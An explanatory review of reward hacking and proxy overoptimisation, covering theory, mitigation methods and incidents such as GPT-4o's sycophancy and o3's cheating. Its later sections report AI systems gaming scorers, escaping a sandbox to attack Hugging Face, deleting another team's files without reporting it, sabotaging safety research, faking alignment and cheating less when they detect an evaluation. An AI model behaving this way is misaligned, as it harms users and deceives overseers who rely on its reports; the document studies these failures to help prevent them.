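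Suppose a chatbot can send up to ten replies an hour. Its designers want helpful replies, but users give one point for a helpful reply and two for a flattering one. The chatbot starts with two of each. The steepest way to raise its rating is to add two flattering replies for every helpful one, until it reaches its limit with four helpful and six flattering. After that, the only way to raise the rating is to replace helpful replies with flattering ones.

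| Stage | Helpful (true reward) | Flattering | Rating (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reaches the limit | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The true reward rises at first because the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is about 63°, which is less than 90°. When the path reaches the boundary of the polytope, it turns to follow it, and moving in the new direction can lower the true reward. If a helpful reply had a higher proxy reward than a flattering one, the same process would end with ten helpful replies. A small change in the proxy can therefore move the final policy from one corner of the polytope to another.

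In 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for commercial systems. They also calculated each optimal policy directly, whereas a neural network cannot change its behaviour in one situation without changing it in others. The theory does support stopping training early, at a point that depends on how far the proxy's direction might be from the true one.

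### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

We cannot tell from most of these results whether an outcome would be disappointing or disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world, such as an untrained robot, mostly falls over. An extremely capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human wishes may rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two.

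Their main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that a proxy must contain for a perfectly capable agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold ‖ unrelated goal)

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the possible environments. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the threshold, and the second's is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half that value's standard deviation.

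If the threshold is 0.5, the other coin's probability is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. If people supplied these by choosing between pairs of outcomes, at one bit per choice, they would have to make at least 4 million choices, which a large company could manage. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far greater. For a coding agent, one outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The designers would need to identify millions or billions of acceptable outcomes in case some proved unattainable. The practical conclusion depends on these rough guesses about size.

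The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. But reward models are useful because they generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes with equal value, but the requirement stays as large as before only if a whole cluster is about as hard to reach as a single outcome in it. A large cluster would normally be easier to reach.

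In this model, causing a catastrophe takes skill, so an agent with limited ability won't cause one. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a huge blackout.

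They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when the proxy may contain only a little information, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting in ignorance, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in the real environment. The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find that amount. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, measures harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, which is easier for designers to picture.

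### Do trained systems behave like this?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that a trained policy seeks reward. Reward only reinforces the behavior that preceded it, so a model rewarded for polite answers may become polite without seeking reward. If so, theorems about the policy with the highest possible proxy reward may describe a policy that training never produces.

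Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept that training doesn't produce a perfect optimiser. The network may be too small to represent the best policy, the training data are only a sample, and engineers stop training before it reaches the best available parameters. But they see this as an additional gap between what the designers want and what the system does. They argue that severe Goodhart failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because nobody can show that these gaps are harmless. This conclusion seems weakly supported, since the lack of a proof that the gaps are harmless is only weak evidence that they cause harm.

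A better reply to Turner's objection is that most of the mechanisms don't require a system to seek reward. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 430 answers, the regressional effect appears even though none of the answers was written to get a high score. Reinforcement spread ChatGPT's goblins with no sign that the model was seeking reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that any system that maximises an objective can exploit flaws in that objective, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. Turner's objection weakens the results that assume a perfect maximiser, particularly those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Marklund and colleagues. But it is less reassuring for models that reason explicitly about how they will be graded, as some recent ones do.

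A more practical objection is that proxies often work. Four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' trials showed no decline, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also says that high proxy rewards early in training tend to reflect genuine quality. This evidence is consistent with the theorems, which mostly concern the limit of optimisation. Designers can rely on a proxy's correlation with the true reward while the policy's outputs resemble those on which they measured it. Experiments with reward models have found useful gains and later declines. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tries to extend the useful range by training against a set of proxies that all correlate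 sufficiently with the true reward.

The fault may also lie in maximising the proxy rather than in the proxy itself. Neth argues against maximising any fixed proxy, but allows that using one may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard". On this view, looking for a perfect proxy is less promising than changing the proxy as its faults appear, or stopping when things get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that changing the proxy can lead to the best outcome, but only if designers can measure how much each feature matters at every stage, and designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Stopping in time only requires judging whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that is hard when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

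## Deciding how hard to optimise a proxy

If optimising a proxy helps only up to a point, engineers need to know where that point is. To find it, they have to measure true quality at many stages of training, and paying people to judge thousands of answers at every stage is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

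### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, scored the results with the gold model, and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

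They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. The gain in gold reward, R, followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constant a reflects how well early proxy gains carry over to the gold score, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors take over. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, and has lost all of it at d = 10. Because d is a square root, that is four times the divergence at the peak. (The numbers are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question.)

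For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, or 106 nats, and the gain falls to zero at d = 28. The constants don't carry over between methods. Changing b to 0.1 would move this peak to a d of about 8,100.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

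However, divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to get the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. The methods' results were more similar when compared by proxy score. The design also leaves out the errors human judges make when they sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, because the gold model is right by definition.

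Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the related methods IPO and SLiC train the policy directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used all three methods to train summarising models of three sizes, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With looser KL limits, it often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Quality declined least with IPO, and hardly declined for the largest IPO model.

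Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss function, which constrains only the answers in the data. Suppose one judge prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B then has the same DPO loss as one that gives each of them 0.5% and puts 99% on an answer nobody has judged. This may also be why the team could not identify good checkpoints from the training loss or the accuracy on preference pairs.

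### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model there is a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a given prompt with probability p. The designers have M comparisons between pairs of responses, collected without knowing which prompt will come up. The reference policy knows nothing about rewards, and the trained policy may diverge from it by at most K nats on average. Its expected gain in true reward, Δ, then satisfies

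Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits, one from the budget and one from the data. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A budget of K nats lets a policy do about as well as choosing the best of e^K draws, so the first limit is roughly σ√(2K). The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other responses, so no budget lets it do better than choosing the best of those 2pM.

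With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7. Raising the KL budget above about 8.7 nats therefore does not increase the bound, which stays at 4.17σ. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 11.0 and the maximum gain to 4.69σ, only about 12% more.

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies for which the achieved gain grows in the same way, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the second logarithm. As the data grow, the two bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other. In this example, ln(p√(2M)) is only 2.0, so we can't tell from the theory where the gains stop between roughly 2 and 8.7 nats. Nobody can measure p directly, and changing it tenfold moves the upper limit by about 2.3 nats. The formula is therefore more useful for scaling a budget that already works than for choosing an initial one. It also predicts that the gains will level off, whereas engineers fear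 that they will decline.

The test of the rule used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, the test measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. If the theory is right, this peak should be linear in √(ln M).

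For the smallest proxy, that line explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The fit was nearly as good for the larger proxies, and for an idealised form of KL-penalised training instead of best-of-n. It held even though the gold rewards checked were somewhat skewed, not normally distributed. When the labels were noisy enough to flip a third of the choices, the share of variation explained dropped to about 95%.

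The evidence is therefore strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. A line in ln M fit almost as well in every case (99.0% in the first) except the smallest proxy with noisy labels, where it fit slightly better. The experiments used no human judgements, and they added data only by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so they don't show what more comparisons per prompt would do.

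### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the obvious way to enforce a budget. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked only by making training settle sooner. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence, so a penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which made the proxy look better than it was. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

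A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also lower final quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 when they used one reward model, and this lowered final quality considerably. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed rewards is another reason not to rely on a penalty alone.

Early stopping takes less work. Engineers save the policy at intervals, have someone judge the saved versions and keep the best. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric analysis supports this method, and nobody has to guess a coefficient in advance. But it needs a measure of quality independent of the proxy, and the chosen version keeps any flaws the policy picked up before its quality peaked. It also stops all learning at once, even if the proxy is still reliable for some kinds of prompt.

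### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same data make partly different errors, so it is harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they give an answer a lower score when the models' scores differ.

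Suppose four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7, while all five score a second answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2, and by the mean minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1.

When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately made wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, the ensembles beat the average single model by around 75% in best-of-n sampling. Performance declined within 12,500 samples under the plain mean, but not under either pessimistic rule. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, prevented the remaining overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance.

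Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed well on ordinary data, but more than half the time they ranked different answers first among the same 16. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did best. On one summarising task, the summaries they chose beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

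But when every member of the ensemble had the same bias, the ensemble had it too. Training a chatbot for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but those trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less to get wrong. No pessimistic rule could have caught these changes, because the ensemble's members didn't disagree about them.

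*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the result of optimising its mean approaches the result of optimising the average reward model, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the ensemble's size. This works well if the average model is right, but adding more models won't correct a bias in that average, such as overrating lists.

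Large ensembles also take a lot of compute to train and run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting several small scoring layers on one shared network and taking the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that engineers can add to a single trained model. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of them. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on weight averaging has used only models from one pretraining run. All these methods save compute by sharing more between the models, so the models probably have more errors in common.

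### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

The usual KL penalty compares what two policies do in the same situation. When an agent acts many times, small differences in action can add up to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a simulation of diabetes care in which the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

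Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the new policy's frequencies to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL when the new policy reaches situations that the reference policy almost never reaches.

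Their theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations the reference policy reaches, and measure both rewards in standard deviations there. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If r is only 0.5, the same rise in the proxy guarantees just 0.07. The formula also suggests a coefficient for the penalty: the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

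The table gives the median true reward from five runs in each of four tests. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
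| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

For glucose, the occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible improvement, while the ordinary penalty recovered none. The chatbot wrote a single response to each prompt, so penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising actions there, and the two penalties differ only in the choice of divergence. The resulting difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

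Each figure uses whichever coefficient did best on the true reward, which real designers can't see. They would have to estimate r from a sample of trusted labels, and a sample from the reference policy gives little information about behaviour that policy almost never shows. Training also requires a second network to estimate the occupancy divergence, since nobody can calculate it exactly in a large environment.

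### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation in another way. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as what experienced staff do. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and chooses one at random in proportion to its original probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. So if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, regardless of where the proxy's errors are.

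Suppose the staff's actions cause an average of $2 of damage each. Choosing at random from the 1% of actions that the proxy scores highest then causes at most $200 of damage on average, and usually far less, since $200 would require all the damage to come from that 1%. If the proxy were perfect and quality followed a normal distribution, the chosen actions would average 2.7 standard deviations above the staff's mean. Choosing from the top fraction q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the staff's distribution, which is 4.6 nats for the top 1%. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as probable. A limit on KL divergence does not, because it doesn't cap how many times more probable an answer can become.

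The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If staff take a disastrous action once in a million times, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 may take it as often as once in 10,000. When an agent quantilises each step separately, the factors multiply, so ten steps with q at 0.1 can make a disaster up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

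### Labelling the answers that training will find

Engineers can correct the proxy on the answers that optimisation will teach the policy to give, instead of limiting optimisation. They often ask experts to label a sample of the current model's answers, then use the labels to correct the reward model. If the reward model's worst mistakes are on rare answers, the sample will probably contain none of them.

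Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling. They first optimise a model against the uncorrected judge to find out what the judge rewards. They then sample answers from that model, keeping less probable answers more often than common ones, and send the kept answers to experts for labelling. They use the labels to correct the judge before training the final model. The method is named after its target distribution, which weights each answer by the highest probability that training against any plausible corrected judge would give it.

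In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations, and an automated judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers corrected the judge with eight labelled notes, drawn either from the original model or from the envelope. The table gives the results after 128 training updates.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
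|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In another experiment, a judge rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to trivia questions. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, but with envelope samples it was 2.1%. Ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000 draws to find every answer worth labelling, while envelope sampling needed 450. As the theory predicts, this ratio of about 31 is close to the inverse of the original model's 1-in-32 chance of giving a wrong answer.

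The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that this assumption usually can't be checked. In the clinical test, the reference quality came from another language model, not from physicians. Envelope sampling prevented harm more than it improved the notes, with a gain of only 0.007 over the untrained model.

### Setting a budget without a gold reward

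Outside experiments there is no gold reward, so a few hundred careful human judgements have to take its place. These judgements should come from people, or at least from tools, that had no part in training the proxy. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models showed less of the decline than a separate evaluator did.

Engineers can estimate the curve before they train anything. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled. Engineers can therefore estimate how the optimised policy would behave by reweighting samples from the reference policy in the same way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that these estimates converge, and they typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. People can judge only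 some of that many samples.

Suppose the reference policy gives four answers with equal probability. The proxy scores them 0, 0, 1 and 2, and experts score them 0, 0, 2 and 0.5.

| β | Divergence (nats) | Proxy average | Expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.98 | 0.53 |

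Of these settings, β = 1 is the best, and at β = 0.25 the policy is worse than it was at the start. The estimate gets less reliable as β falls, because a few high-scoring samples carry nearly all the weight. It also can't account for answers that were never sampled. It therefore makes sense to start with a somewhat tighter budget than the table indicates, and to use some of the labels for answers from a policy already optimised against the proxy, as in envelope sampling.

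A divergence that suits this idealised policy may not suit real training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the best possible reward at each divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. For reinforcement learning, the proxy score at the estimated peak is probably a better guide than the divergence, given what Gao and colleagues found about comparing methods.

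Training still needs checks, and they should begin early, since some of Rafailov and colleagues' models peaked in the first quarter of a pass through the data. At each saved version, judges who don't know which is which can compare its answers with the reference policy's. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A fall from 62% to 55% between two versions is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is a good reason to return to the earlier version. Comparing the length of answers and their use of lists and repeated phrases with the preference data can reveal biases that all members of an ensemble share. Picking the version with the best win rate favours versions that scored well by chance, so the chosen one needs a fresh set of comparisons.

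If quality falls before the policy is good enough, the usual next step is to collect new comparisons on its current answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b d ln k to the gain. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 3.1 to 7.3. They didn't test the calculation's assumptions that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Adding comparisons to the original dataset helps much less. By Aouad and colleagues' bound, doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats more.

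## Recognising proxy failure in deployed and frontier models

Companies test a model in several ways before releasing it, and all of the tests can miss a failing proxy. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

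### A reward that favoured flattery

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The fault therefore lay partly in how the company combined its rewards.

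Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the staff who try out each new model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the model based on the favourable results.

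The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that training had just started to reward. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the test. The standard question sets didn't have this problem, but they didn't measure flattery either, so the testers' impressions were the only warning.

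Two days of early usage and user feedback made it clear that OpenAI's GPT‑4o update was sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure, since someone whom a chatbot encouraged to quit a job may press thumbs-up that evening but regret the decision a year later. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results are good.

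### What engagement ranking promoted

Social media companies have ranked posts by short-term reactions for much longer. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in early 2023 and published the results as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They surveyed about 800 users on both the posts that the ranking chose for them and the latest posts from the accounts they followed.

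Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political posts, which they said made them feel worse about their political opponents. An average over all posts would have hidden this, because engagement was a tolerable proxy on most subjects but a bad one on politics.

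Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but may have shown people fewer posts from the other political side. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, though probably a better one here. The audit covered one platform over a few weeks.

### Reward hacking in frontier training

Models can cheat on programming tasks even when a computer runs the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. Asked to make a program faster, o3 instead found the answer that the scoring code had already calculated and returned it. On another set of software tasks, it cheated in less than 1% of runs. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether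 such behaviour matched its designers' intentions, it answered no every time, which suggests it could tell that they would disapprove.

Anthropic then studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) continued training a pretrained model on ordinary text mixed with invented articles about ways to cheat, which made up 1% of the mix. One trick was to end a program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests never ran. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and where these tricks would work.

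At about the time the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six of the team's evaluations. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do this. The scores did not rise in a comparison run that discouraged cheating. The invented articles made cheating start sooner than it otherwise might have, so the experiment is better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often it would arise without them.

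*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

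### Measuring whether a model pursues the grader's approval

A model can cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about who scores it. Reward-seeking is broader and means that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a case in which someone asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

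Transcripts like this one are a poor measure because a model can act on such a belief without writing it down, and it may not believe what a prompt claims about its grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by training them further on invented articles and textbooks. If the articles say that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and a model starts using them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them or simply have seen the term many times.

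To rule out these explanations, they train two copies of the model. For copy A, the articles say that the grader rewards comprehensions while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For copy B, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is copy A's rate of using comprehensions minus copy B's. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| The model | Copy A uses comprehensions | Copy B uses comprehensions | Grader gap |
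|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 20% | +60 |
| Follows the developer | 20% | 80% | −60 |
| Likes comprehensions anyway | 80% | 80% | 0 |

They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. When the articles set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. So training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

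The same thing happened in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's honesty depended much less on this belief. The second test, in which the model had to falsify reports or face a penalty, gave a similar result.

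To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another team had deliberately trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

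In the late versions of o3, beliefs about reward had a causal effect on behaviour, which is evidence against a broad reading of Turner's argument that trained models don't seek reward. But the evidence comes from one training run of a 2025 model, before safety training, and the method can't distinguish valuing approval for its own sake from valuing it as a means to something else.

### Current rates

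The security company Gray Swan started publishing independent measurements on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and did not report it.

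| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The exact order among the lowest rates means little, since a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

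Rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 somewhat older models, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for one of DeepSeek's R1 models. Models cheat far more on coding problems with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of 37.5% on such problems, down from 45.0% for Opus 4.6. Rates are far lower in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored inside the company. This is consistent with Gray Swan's 14.1% for the same model, because most everyday work offers little reason to cheat, a single run can contain hundreds of outputs, and Anthropic counted a narrower set of acts.

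Models seem especially prone to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a UK government test cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, often by searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

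### Whether falling rates show a cure

The decline in cheating is probably real. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly, and the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is larger than the uncertainty in the newer model's score. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a model could also get a low rate on a test if it had stopped cheating only where it predicts a grader would object.

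Some recent evidence points to the second. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task built to tempt models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. On closer reading, some runs that had looked honest contained false statements about what the code did. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one line in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

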